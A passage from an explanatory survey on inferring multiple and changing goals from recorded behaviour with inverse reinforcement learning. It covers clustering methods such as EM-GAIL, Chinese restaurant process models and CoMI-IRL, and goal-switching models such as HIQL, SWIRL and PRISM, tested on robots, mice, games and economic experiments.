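K-means sorts some behaviours much better than others. Mone and colleagues gave it recordings of simulated robots and the correct number of groups. It sorted the recordings perfectly on two tasks, but on two others, where the behaviours overlapped, it scored only 0.43 and 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Shared moves don't have to be a problem for a mixture that assigns whole runs to goals. Drivers heading for three different towns may all use the same motorway until the first exit. If every reward makes those shared moves equally probable, they multiply every P(τ | θₖ) by the same factor and cancel out of the responsibilities, so only the moves after the exit affect the assignment. In practice, fitted rewards won't agree exactly. If the wrong reward makes each of 100 shared moves 2% more probable than the right reward does, the errors multiply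 to odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward before the driver reaches an exit.

*Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) studies methods that assign single moves instead. Like the method that Tucker and colleagues tried on Atari, these are adversarial, so a judging network supplies the learner's reward. An earlier method, InfoGAIL, uses one judging network for all the goals and adds a bonus for moves that reveal which goal the learner is pursuing. On the motorway, a driver's moves can't reveal the destination, so the learner is penalised even if it drives perfectly. If n goals share a move, the best possible guess at the goal is right with probability 1/n, and the learner loses λ × ln n, where λ is the weight of the bonus. With three towns, the loss is about 1.1λ.

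Their own method, EM-GAIL, removes the bonus, and its judge evaluates moves for each goal separately. A learner pursuing goal k must produce moves that look like those of demonstrators with goal k. Another network estimates the responsibilities by training on the learner's moves, whose goals are known, and then labeling the demonstrators' moves. Bighashdel and colleagues proved that if training reaches its optimum, a perfectly imitated move loses no reward by being shared.

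To measure overlap, they defined *separability*. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the demonstrators' states and actions, measured the share of moves it assigned to the right goal, and rescaled that share so that guessing scores 0 and perfect assignment scores 1. In a simple driving task with two destinations, they reduced separability by moving the second destination closer to the first. InfoGAIL drove well until separability fell to about 0.2, then got worse. EM-GAIL was hardly affected. A single-goal method failed at every distance.

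They also gave simulated robots several goals. The Hopper robot could move forward, move backward or stand still, and the Half Cheetah could move forward, move backward or flip. Reacher, a robot arm, had up to four balls to reach for. The table shows how many of the demonstrators' moves each method assigned to the right goal.

| Robot and number of goals | Gaussian mixture | InfoGAIL | EM-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
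| Hopper, 2 | 95.8% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Hopper, 3 | 81.6% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Half Cheetah, 3 | 68.3% | 79.5% | 96.5% |
| Reacher, 2 | 88.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Reacher, 3 | 62.8% | 72.0% | 97.1% |
| Reacher, 4 | 52.6% | 52.4% | 96.8% |

The two adversarial methods perform about equally well when the goals are easy to separate, but EM-GAIL is far better when they are not. With four balls, Reacher's separability is about 0.37, yet EM-GAIL sorts nearly every move correctly. Low separability therefore means that a Gaussian mixture has trouble telling the goals apart, though the recordings can still contain the information needed to do so.

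Both the measure and the test results are hard to apply to real play. Calculating separability requires the true labels, so nobody can use it to choose a method for an unlabelled archive. The tests used artificial experts trained on each goal by reinforcement learning, and the researchers supplied the number of goals. A beginner who heads for the treasure but keeps getting lost would be harder to sort by goal.

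### Using several runs by the same player

If the archive records who played, a mixture can assign players instead of runs. The only change is to multiply the probabilities of all of a player's runs before computing the responsibility. With slopes of −1 and +1 on the three-route level, one A run gives a responsibility of 0.88 for the runner reward, two give 0.98 and three give 0.998.

Snoswell and colleagues tested their clustered start on a version of the problem in which the algorithm knows which agent made each run, and it made little difference. They suggest that the test may have been too easy, with only two goals, or that grouping the runs by agent had already removed much of the uncertainty.

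Assigning each player to a single goal is a mistake if players change goals between runs, as Niftski does when he switches speedrun categories. A player who takes route A once and route C once gets a responsibility of 0.5, the same as a player whose runs are ambiguous, even though each run is fairly clear on its own.

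## How many goals are there?

Snoswell and colleagues could set their algorithm to find three goals because they had built the three kinds of agent themselves. Nobody can know in advance how many goals the players of a real game have. Bartle's types would suggest four, Yee's survey ten, and the leaderboards of the November NetHack tournament 17, but none of these numbers comes from the recordings that the algorithm has to sort.

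If K is too low, the algorithm has to merge goals. With K = 1 on the three-route level, runners and collectors share a reward that makes all three routes equally good, which suits neither group. If K is too high, the algorithm may split one goal, for instance by separating collectors who fetch the treasure in different orders. The fit to the recordings can't reveal this mistake, because an extra reward can copy an existing one and so never makes the best fit worse. Each extra goal therefore needs a penalty, or a researcher who goes by the fit alone will keep adding goals until every recording has its own.

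### Letting a recording open a new group

The *Chinese restaurant process* is a rule for dividing things into groups without fixing the number of groups beforehand. It takes its name from a picture of customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to α (alpha), a number the researcher chooses. If M − 1 recordings already have groups, the probabilities for the next one are

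P(group k) = nₖ / (M − 1 + α) and P(new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

where nₖ is the number of recordings already in group k.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim give each table its own reward function. They multiply the restaurant's probability for each table by the probability of the recording under that table's reward. A recording therefore tends to join a large table whose reward explains it well, and may start a new table if no existing reward does.

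Suppose α is 1 and the algorithm has already grouped nine runs on the three-route level, six with a runner reward (slope −2.8) and three with a collector reward (slope +2.8). The tenth run takes route B, which is not the best route under either reward. The algorithm draws a random reward for the possible new group, and in this example that reward is equal for all three routes.

| Group | Probability from the restaurant rule | Probability of route B under its reward | Probability after seeing the run |
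|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 60% | 6% | 40% |
| Collectors | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| New group | 10% | 33% | 39% |

If the run had taken route A instead, the new group's chance would have been about 6%.

The researcher no longer chooses K but still has to choose α, which affects how many groups are expected before any moves are examined. With α = 1, the expected number is six or seven for the 380 MiniDungeons recordings and about 15 for the 1.5 million human games in the NetHack dataset. With α = 5, the numbers are about 22 and 64. The recordings can lead to a different K, but a researcher who reports that an algorithm "discovered" 20 goals should also report α.

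Choi and Kim fit the model by sampling:

1. For each recording, the algorithm proposes a group by the restaurant rule. If the group is new, it draws a reward from the *prior*, the researcher's initial distribution over rewards.
2. If the proposed reward makes the recording more probable than its current reward does, the recording moves. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
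3. The algorithm nudges each group's reward towards a better fit, adds some random noise, and accepts or rejects the change by a similar test.
4. It repeats these steps many times. A group disappears when its last recording leaves.

They compared this with expectation-maximisation (EM) on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. The first drove fast in the left lane and the second drove fast in the right lane, both avoiding collisions. The third drove slowly and hit other cars. Each supplied three recordings.

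| Method | Average number of groups found | Average reward lost by using the inferred goals |
|---|---|---|
| EM, at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Restaurant rule, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 |
| A separate reward for every recording | not applicable | 0.52 |

EM did much worse when the maximum number of groups was set to the true number than when it was set to twice that number. Choi and Kim attribute this to EM stopping at poor solutions, which extra groups probably help it avoid. So even a researcher who knows the true K may get better results by starting with a larger one.

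### Five goals from four Mario players

Choi and Kim also tested the method on a simulator of *Mario Bros*, with three recordings from each of four players. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and a player they call Speedy Gonzales avoided both. All four tried to reach the end of the level. The algorithm found five groups.

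| Group | Recordings | Weight on killing an enemy | Weight on collecting a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three by the expert, one by the coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Two by the coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Two by the enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | One by the enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| 5 | Three by Speedy Gonzales | −1.00 | −1.00 |

EM did worse even after 100 restarts. With K set to 4, it used only three groups, and one of them mixed recordings by the expert, the coin collector and the enemy killer.

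Choi and Kim count one error, the coin collector's run placed in the expert's group. But the method also split the enemy killer's runs between groups 3 and 4, which look more like one goal than two. The rewards inferred for these groups favor and penalize the same things, differing mainly in how strongly they penalize coins, and artificial players using the two rewards picked up almost the same number of coins (7.55 and 7.85 per level).

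The reward for Speedy Gonzales has a different problem. The algorithm's eight features included coins, kills, damage and moving right, but not time. The reward therefore describes a player who skips coins to save time as someone who dislikes coins. No matter how many groups a method can create, it can describe a new goal only in terms of the features it has.

### Larger rewards and longer computations

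*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) applies the restaurant rule to neural-network rewards. All the intentions share a large base network, which turns a description of the situation into useful features, and each intention has its own small network that turns those features into a reward. When a demonstration opens a new group, the program adds another small network, which can use what the base has learned from all the demonstrations so far.

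The experiments used a grid of coloured squares where the reward depended on how many neighbouring squares had a certain colour, and varied the true number of intentions from one to six. Versions that fixed the number of intentions, K, at 2 or 5 imitated the demonstrators worse when that number was wrong, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. The best α was between 0.5 and 1. Lower values gave too few intentions and higher values too many, and both made the imitation worse. The method needs a complete model of how the environment responds to each action, which is easy to supply for a grid but very hard for a commercial game.

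The algorithm needs more computation as the number of groups grows, because it has to work out how a player with each reward would behave. In the worst case, every demonstration has its own group. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) saves time by improving each reward by only one step before sorting the demonstrations again, and by resampling so that unlikely groups drop out. On a small driving grid, each round still took 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a single reward.

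That much computation is impractical on bigger tasks. Mone and colleagues estimated that one round of a related Bayesian method, with a neural-network reward, would take about 50 hours on 30,000 recorded moves from a simulated robot. A shortcut that avoids planning ran quickly but found almost none of the true groups on any of their five tasks.

The number of goals a program finds can depend on how long it runs and how its work is divided. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's approach and gave it 20 runs by two kinds of agent, one that liked red objects and one that liked blue. With α = 5, it found two groups and sorted every run correctly after 500 rounds, but after 300 rounds it had found three groups and made many mistakes. Dividing the work among 16 processors produced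 16 to 18 groups, because tiny numerical differences made the program count copies of the same reward as separate goals.

The program can also find the right number of groups and still make mistakes in sorting. When Katupilla and Lakshminath added agents that liked black objects, it found three groups but scored only 0.58 for sorting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grid turned out to contain no blue objects, so the agents that liked blue could only avoid red, and their runs looked much like those of the agents that liked black. On a different grid, which had all three colours, the program briefly found three groups, then kept merging two of them.

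### Sorting behaviour before looking for goals

The adversarial methods in the InfoGAIL family handle bigger tasks, but they fix K. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the learner a code, one of K labels, at the start of each run, and the bonus for moves that reveal a goal depends on that code. The researcher has to know beforehand how often each label should occur. To separate three kinds of circular path, Li and colleagues supplied three equally likely codes. *Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to demonstrations in which some behaviours are much more common than others, using a few labelled examples.

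Mone and colleagues argue that such methods try to do two jobs at once, so that a failure to learn one goal also spoils the sorting. Their own method, CoMI-IRL, does the jobs separately:

1. A neural network turns each run into a short list of numbers. It learns to give similar lists to two slightly altered versions of the same run and to segments of that run, and different lists to different runs. It uses no rewards or labels.
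2. The program links each run to the runs with the most similar lists. If the network of links falls into separate pieces, those are the clusters. If it stays connected, the program looks for densely linked communities and keeps the division that changes least when it slightly alters the settings.
3. Ordinary single-goal IRL then learns a reward for each cluster.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots. Reacher is an arm that moves its tip to one of six targets, and Pusher is an arm that pushes a cylinder to one of six places. Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah each move forward, move backward or keep their balance. Artificial experts supplied 100 runs for each goal.

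The main comparison was with Ess-InfoGAIL, which also received labels for a subset of runs equal in size to 1% of the unlabelled data. When K was too low, the researchers removed the labels for the surplus goals but kept the unlabelled runs for those goals. When K was too high, they duplicated labels. The scores below measure how much information the clusters give about the programmed goals, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

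| Task and number of programmed goals | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher, 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker2D, 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper, 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the right K on every task, and often did much worse with a wrong one. CoMI-IRL matched or beat it on every task without being given K. The comparison may slightly favour CoMI-IRL, because Mone and colleagues adjusted some of its settings for each task but used the published settings for Ess-InfoGAIL. Still, the gaps are large, and the learned lists of numbers clearly help when behaviours overlap. On Reacher, the same kind of clustering scored 0.01 when applied to the raw runs instead.

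They also measured how far the recovered rewards were from the programmed ones. On their scale, equivalent rewards score 0, unrelated rewards score about 0.71, and opposite rewards score 1. The table gives the better of two versions of CoMI-IRL, which used different IRL methods in the last step.

| Task | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL with the right K |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.37 | 0.62 |
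| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Walker2D | 0.58 | 0.68 |

CoMI-IRL is closer on all four, though its rewards for Hopper and Walker2D are still far from the true ones despite good sorting. These distances are also poor evidence about K. On HalfCheetah, the simple k-means algorithm used 12 clusters, four times the true number, and its rewards were at a distance of 0.36 from the true ones. If an algorithm splits one goal into four clusters, each cluster can still reflect that goal, so the rewards may be fine even when the count is badly wrong.

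### Six targets and twelve clusters

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters instead of six. Mone and colleagues compared elbow angles and found that each target had two clusters, because the arm can reach the same point with its elbow bent either way. For one target, the average angle was −0.92 radians in one cluster and +1.96 in the other.

A method that separated the six targets perfectly and then split each group in half would get the same sorting score of 0.84. CoMI-IRL therefore probably made few mistakes about the targets, and scored lower because it picked up a real difference in behaviour that the labels don't record. Mone and colleagues see this as an advantage, since someone using the robot can choose how it bends. They define a behavioural mode to include the strategy as well as the task, so 12 modes is a reasonable answer.

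Counting each cluster as a separate goal overstates how many goals the arm had, because two clusters can share a target and differ only in which way the arm bends. The programmed reward depended only on the distance from the tip to the target, but the reward learned from one cluster also penalised bending the other way. Its average distance from the true reward was 0.71, about the same as an unrelated reward. Combining the rewards for the two bends, by taking whichever was higher in each situation, reduced the distance to 0.54. This requires knowing which clusters share a target, and nobody has that information for an archive of anonymous play.

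Sorting players by behaviour can easily overcount their goals. Suppose two corridors of equal length lead to the exit, and two players both want to get there fast. One always goes left and the other always goes right. Sorting will probably put them in separate clusters, though they have the same goal.

Starting from rewards doesn't necessarily avoid this. If the reward can depend only on steps and treasure, both corridors are equally good and one reward covers both players. But if the features also record which corridor a player took, the algorithm can fit one reward that favors the left corridor and another that favors the right. With five runs from each player, these two rewards make the recordings about 1,000 times as probable as one shared reward does, so a method that groups whole players will tend to split them. Whether the corridor counts as part of the goal depends largely on which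 features the researcher included.

Play on a different level would be better evidence. If the left corridor were 20 steps longer and the first player switched to the right, that would show the left corridor was only a means to an end. If they kept going left, they might care about the corridor for some reason, or just be following a habit.

Players in the same cluster can also have different goals. In MiniDungeons, a player who wants a fast time and a player who is afraid of the monsters may walk the same path to the exit, and any method that sorts by behaviour will put them together. So the number of clusters may be higher or lower than the number of goals.

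### A new goal or just noise?

Some goals are too rare or too strange for anyone to have listed them beforehand, and exploit-seeking is often both. The restaurant rule can create a new group for a single recording. Choi and Kim built a display that shows the probability that a gamer's behaviour belongs to each known group or to a new one. To save time, they represent the new group by a reward fitted only to the recording being classified. This probably overstates the probability of a new group, because a reward fitted to one recording will usually explain it better than a reward fitted to many people.

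A huge archive makes a new goal less likely at the outset, but the evidence from a long game easily outweighs this. With α = 1, the rule favours joining a group of 750,000 NetHack games over starting a new one by 750,000 to 1. Over the 3,766 turns of a median human game, a new reward can overcome those odds by making each move about 0.4% more probable on average. An exploit might do that, but so might a habit of searching every corner. Such a reward is hard to find in practice, because one drawn at random will rarely fit an unusual player.

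An exploit may not show up as a new goal. Rajasekaran and colleagues' formula includes the probability that the game responds to each action as it did. If their model of *Prince of Persia* treated exit doors as solid, a run in which the Prince walks through one would have zero probability under every reward, including a new one, which would be a useful warning that the model of the game is wrong. Choi and Kim multiply only the probabilities of the player's choices, so their method could instead infer that the player likes selecting "Game End".

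Small groups are hard to interpret even without exploits. Rajasekaran and colleagues generated 50 driving runs in a robot simulator, half aggressive and half evasive, and their algorithm sorted them into groups of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1. The two large groups matched the two styles. The researchers attributed the other ten runs to inconsistencies in how they had generated the driving, and praised the algorithm for setting such runs aside. They could judge this because they had generated the runs themselves. Researchers studying an archive of real play would lack that knowledge, so they might not be able to tell whether a group of five was five confused people or the only five who had found a glitch.

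CoMI-IRL makes this decision with a fixed threshold, discarding any cluster smaller than five runs or 2% of the data, whichever is larger. In the NetHack dataset, the threshold would be about 30,000 games, so even a cluster of all the roughly 22,000 wins would be discarded.

To recognise behaviour that arrives later, Mone and colleagues retrain the network on old and new runs while penalising changes to the old lists of numbers. A new run joins an existing cluster only if it lies very close to the centre. The program groups the rest and learns rewards for any new clusters. They tested this by holding back some of the goals and adding them later. CoMI-IRL found the expected number of clusters on Reacher and Pusher, but it split the single new behaviour into three clusters on one of the other tasks and into two on the remaining two tasks. All the added runs came from new goals, so the test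 doesn't show how often the method would mistake a familiar goal for a new one.

Repetition is probably the best way to tell a rare goal from noise. A researcher could fit a reward to half of the odd runs and check whether it predicts the other half better than the large groups' rewards do. The test should find a shared goal among five people using the same door trick, provided the features record the trick, but not among five players who were confused in different ways. This test needs more than one run, so the first player to find an exploit will look like noise until they use it again or somebody copies them.

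## What if a player changes goals during play?

A MiniDungeons player starts a level with 40 hit points and goes after the treasure. After three fights the hero has nine left and the next fight could be fatal, so the player runs for the exit. Another player, whose hero is still in good health, turns back at the same point out of boredom.

The mixture models and whole-run clustering described so far assign each run a single goal, which doesn't fit a player who changes goals during play. Suppose that at every move the hero can step towards the nearest treasure or towards the exit. A collector chooses the treasure 80% of the time, and a runner chooses the exit 80% of the time. Somebody makes eight moves in this order: treasure, treasure, exit, treasure, treasure, exit, exit, exit. Because there are four moves of each kind, the run is equally probable under both goals, and each goal gets a responsibility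 of 0.5. The model can't distinguish this player, who probably pursued one goal and then the other, from one who wavered throughout.

Longer runs can make the model confidently wrong. If a player takes 40 steps towards treasure and then 20 towards the exit, the odds favour a collector by about a trillion to one (4²⁰), and the model treats all 20 exit steps as errors. This also distorts the refitted reward, which would make a step towards treasure only 67% likely if every collector's run ended that way. Collectors would then seem more careless than they are.

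A player can change direction without changing goals, though. Somebody who wants to collect treasure and survive will keep collecting while healthy and leave when a fight could kill them. One reward function explains both behaviors, as long as the state includes hit points. Boredom isn't part of the state, so a model needs a hidden variable to explain the bored player.

### Tracking a hidden goal

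A *hidden Markov model* lets the goal change at any move. It has starting probabilities for the goals, a table Λ (lambda) of the chances of switching from each goal to every other, and a policy for each goal from IRL. "Markov" means that the next goal depends only on the current one, however long the player has had it.

To work out the goal at each move, the model goes through the run twice. The *forward pass* starts at the beginning and computes, for each goal k,

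Fₜ(k) = πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) × the sum over j of Fₜ₋₁(j) Λⱼₖ

where πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the recorded action under goal k, and Λⱼₖ is the chance of going from goal j to goal k. (At the first move, the starting probability replaces the sum.) The *backward pass* starts at the end, with B equal to 1, and measures how well each goal fits what happened next:

Bₜ(k) = the sum over j of Λₖⱼ πⱼ(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) Bₜ₊₁(j)

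The probability of goal k at move t, given the whole run, is Fₜ(k) × Bₜ(k) divided by the sum of that product over all goals.

We can apply this to the eight moves. Suppose the two goals are equally likely at the start and the player has a 10% chance of switching before each later move. After one step towards treasure, the chance that the player wants the exit is 20%. Allowing for a switch raises it to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The second step towards treasure then lowers it to 0.26 × 0.2 / (0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.8), or 8%.

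| Move | Direction | Chance of the exit goal, from the moves so far | Chance of the exit goal, from the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treasure | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | Treasure | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | Exit | 44% | 26% |
| 4 | Treasure | 17% | 23% |
| 5 | Treasure | 7% | 33% |
| 6 | Exit | 43% | 79% |
| 7 | Exit | 76% | 90% |
| 8 | Exit | 91% | 91% |

Moves 3 and 6 look almost identical when they happen. In hindsight, move 3 was probably a slip or a detour, because the player went back to the treasure. Move 6 was probably the start of the run for the exit.

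Expectation-maximisation works much as before, but it now fits each reward to individual moves, weighted by these probabilities, and also estimates the switching chances. The forward pass covers every pair of previous and current goals at each move, so its computation time grows with K².

### Gradual or sudden changes in mice

Most of the evidence on changing goals comes from mice. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes mice exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points, where each mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not short of water and had no water port.

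Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assumed that a mouse's goals change gradually. Their method, dynamic IRL, describes the reward for being in place s at time t as

rₜ(s) = w₁ₜ u₁(s) + w₂ₜ u₂(s) + …

Each u is a *goal map*, which gives every place in the maze a value, and each w is a weight that drifts by small random steps. From 200 runs by thirsty mice, the method found one map with high value at the water port and another with high value at the entrance, which the researchers call home. Water was worth more at first, but home was worth more after about six seconds. For the mice that weren't thirsty, the method found a home map and an "explore" map with high value across much of the maze.

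*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that goals change suddenly. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), combines a hidden Markov model with a fast way to fit each reward. Under the exponential rule, the ratio of two actions' probabilities determines the difference between their expected returns. The program can therefore count what the animal did in each place and solve linear equations for the rewards. A second version works without a model of the environment.

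Zhu and colleagues first tested HIQL on 1,024 simulated runs across a grid of 25 squares. The agent headed for the far corner, but each time it hit a barrier it had a 30% chance of switching between going on and going home. If it was still travelling at the eighth step, it had a 50% chance of giving up. HIQL predicted held-out moves better than dynamic IRL, and with enough runs it predicted them almost as well as the agent's true policy did. But dynamic IRL, with the right smoothness setting, was more accurate at recovering the value of each situation for the goal of reaching the corner, with an error of 2.97 compared with HIQL's 5.58. For giving up, HIQL's error was 6.39, and dynamic IRL performed poorly on that goal.

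HIQL also predicted the behaviour of both thirsty and non-thirsty mice better. After a penalty for extra parameters, the best model for each group had two goals, which the researchers named "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice and "exploring" and "tired" for the others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that natural behaviour may change in steps. That may be right, but some of HIQL's advantage comes from how it fits rewards, since it beat dynamic IRL in the simulated test even when both had only one goal. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best of ten random starts, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

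In another experiment, nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. The researchers found that either two or three intentions were reasonable, and chose three because that was easier to interpret.

| Inferred intention | Usual behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after getting water, switches after getting none | 86% |
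| Disengaged | Stays after getting water, chooses at random after getting none | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches whatever happened last time | 56% |

These look more like strategies than goals. The mice presumably wanted water throughout, and trying the other spout was a sensible way to check whether the water had moved. A game player who tests a wall for secret doors may also still want treasure.

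### Switches that depend on the past

The Markov assumption is unrealistic for games because, with a fixed switching chance of 10%, a hero with 40 hit points is as likely to give up on treasure as a hero with nine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method in which the chance of switching depends on where the animal is, and the reward depends on its last two positions. Ke, Wu and colleagues applied SWIRL to 238 recordings of the thirsty mice, each 500 moves long. Earlier studies had used selected stretches of about 20 moves.

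SWIRL found three goals: water, home and exploring. The stretches it labelled "water" consistently ended around the time the mouse reached the port. Simpler versions, including one equivalent to HIQL, switched rapidly between goals and labelled some stretches "water" when the mouse never got there. But longer memories soon require a lot of computation, because two positions in this maze already give 127², or 16,129, combinations, and three would give about two million.

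Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the switching table with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. At each move, their method, PRISM, gives every goal a weight f. The responsibility of goal k for that move is then

fₖ πₖ(a | s) / the sum over j of fⱼ πⱼ(a | s)

Once the network has produced its weights, this calculation doesn't depend on the goal at any other move. The posterior therefore *factorises*, meaning that the probability of a whole sequence of goals is the product of the probabilities at each move. PRISM makes K calculations per move instead of K². For 500 moves and ten goals, it makes about 5,000 calculations instead of 50,000.

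The saving matters less when other steps take most of the time. On the mouse data, computing responsibilities took 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second round, so a slower method would have made little difference. On a larger robot dataset, it took 4.10 seconds out of 8.54.

The simpler calculation also has drawbacks. The network processes a run from start to finish, so later moves can't change its estimates for earlier ones, as they did for moves 3 and 6 in the example. The formula itself also doesn't discourage constant switching. For the mice, Sheng and colleagues added penalties for abrupt changes in the weights.

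Researchers tested PRISM in three settings. The first was a simulated grid where the agent became more likely to change goals each time it hit a barrier. A hidden counter tracked the agent's frustration, so a memoryless model couldn't represent the switching correctly. PRISM was best at predicting moves held out from training, but its advantage in recovering the agent's values was less clear.

| Method | Value error, reaching the corner | Value error, giving up |
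|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One fixed reward, same fitting method | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but in their figures the fixed reward had a lower error for one of them. PRISM's lead over HIQL is well within the uncertainty for the goal of reaching the corner (0.11) and only a little larger than either method's uncertainty for the goal of giving up (0.52).

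On the mouse maze, PRISM had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because PRISM's network receives the current action along with the current position. If the score uses the resulting weights, PRISM's predictions partly depend on the moves they are supposed to predict.

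The third setting was BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. PRISM divided the recordings into stretches of approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Predictions kept improving up to six goals, the most the researchers tried, but they reported four because with more goals the stretches became too short to name. Arguably, a person who picks up a cup to move it has one goal throughout, and PRISM has found the stages of the task rather than changes of goal.

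The researchers judged the goals interpretable by examining the results themselves. In the maze, the "water" policy led to the port, the "home" policy converged on the entrance, and the boundaries between stretches lined up with visits to those places. The three goals also matched SWIRL's. This is reasonable evidence for goals that an event such as drinking can confirm, but weaker evidence for exploring, which has no such event. Sheng and colleagues don't report asking anyone else to name the stretches without seeing their labels.

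### Switching or weighing?

A player who turns from treasure to the exit may have dropped one goal for another, or may have wanted both all along and weighed them differently as the level went on. In *RIDGE*, Mohammed Shifan, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial player for Crafter, a survival game, with separate rewards for exploring, surviving, making tools and fighting. The weight on each reward depends on the situation, so survival counts for more when the character is starving. A *sharpness* setting controls how abruptly the weights change. At zero, all four rewards always count equally, and at very high values the player comes close to pursuing one goal at a time. *RIDGE* doesn't infer anyone's goals, but it suggests that switching goals and weighing them differently differ in degree.

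Choices that offer a good compromise could help to separate them. Imagine a level with three routes:

- The short route takes 10 steps and has no treasure.
- The middle route takes 14 steps and has four treasures.
- The long route takes 40 steps and has six treasures.

A player who cares only about speed will prefer the short route, one who cares only about treasure will prefer the long route, and one who thinks a treasure is worth five steps will prefer the middle route. One run may still not be enough to tell players apart, because a collector who gets bored after four treasures might leave at the same point as the player who weighs treasure against steps. Over several attempts, the player who weighs both should keep leaving when the remaining treasure isn't worth the walk, while the bored collector should leave at less predictable moments.

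Gradual and sudden changes are harder to distinguish, especially in averages. Suppose 100 players all suddenly head for the exit, at times spread evenly between their 10th and 50th moves. The share heading for the exit then rises steadily, by 2.5 percentage points per move, although nobody changed gradually. Dynamic IRL can produce the same false impression because it fits one set of changing weights to all the runs. Ashwood and colleagues reduced the problem by first selecting similar runs, but the maze data can't rule it out. Researchers need individual runs with many revealing choices around the time of the change, since one choice in the eight-move example shifts the odds by only a factor of four.

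Even perfect recordings leave some ambiguity. A reward that can change at every move can explain any run by favoring each action when the player takes it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by assuming, for example, that the reward switched as few times as possible or that all the rewards depend on a few shared features. A program that looks for the fewest switches will report few of them, so its answer is poor evidence that players rarely change goals.

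We could learn more from an experiment than from further modelling. If the hero with nine hit points finds a potion and goes back for the treasure, low health was probably the reason for leaving, and a single reward that values both treasure and survival would be enough to explain the behaviour. A player who left out of boredom should keep walking even after finding the potion.

### People who switch every other round

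Researchers have inferred weighted motives for players of *World of Warcraft*, but nobody appears to have tried these switching methods on recordings of people playing video games. The closest case is *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), which applied HIQL to 2,938 people playing public goods games in the laboratory. In each round, players decide how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits the whole group, although each would earn more by keeping their own money. They then see the others' average contribution.

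When the model allowed for two intentions, to cooperate and to hold back, it reproduced familiar types such as people who always give and people who never do. It also identified 21.4% of participants as "Switchers", who often switched between cooperating and holding back from one round to the next. Earlier studies tended to put such people in a leftover category like "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues argue that the switching is a real pattern, and that groups should be patient with someone who stops giving, because they may soon start again.

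It is doubtful that Switchers alternate between two goals. Their estimated chance of switching was 39–48% per round. If it were 50%, knowing a player's current intention would not help predict the next one, and the model would make the same predictions as a single policy of randomly giving or holding back. Because the estimates are only a little below 50%, they provide only slight evidence of two separate intentions.

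Switchers made up 41% of participants in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people experiment early on and then settle down. If so, the same may be true of video games, and a method that uses only a player's first few minutes could wrongly classify learning the game as a taste for variety.

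## What have these methods found in real players?

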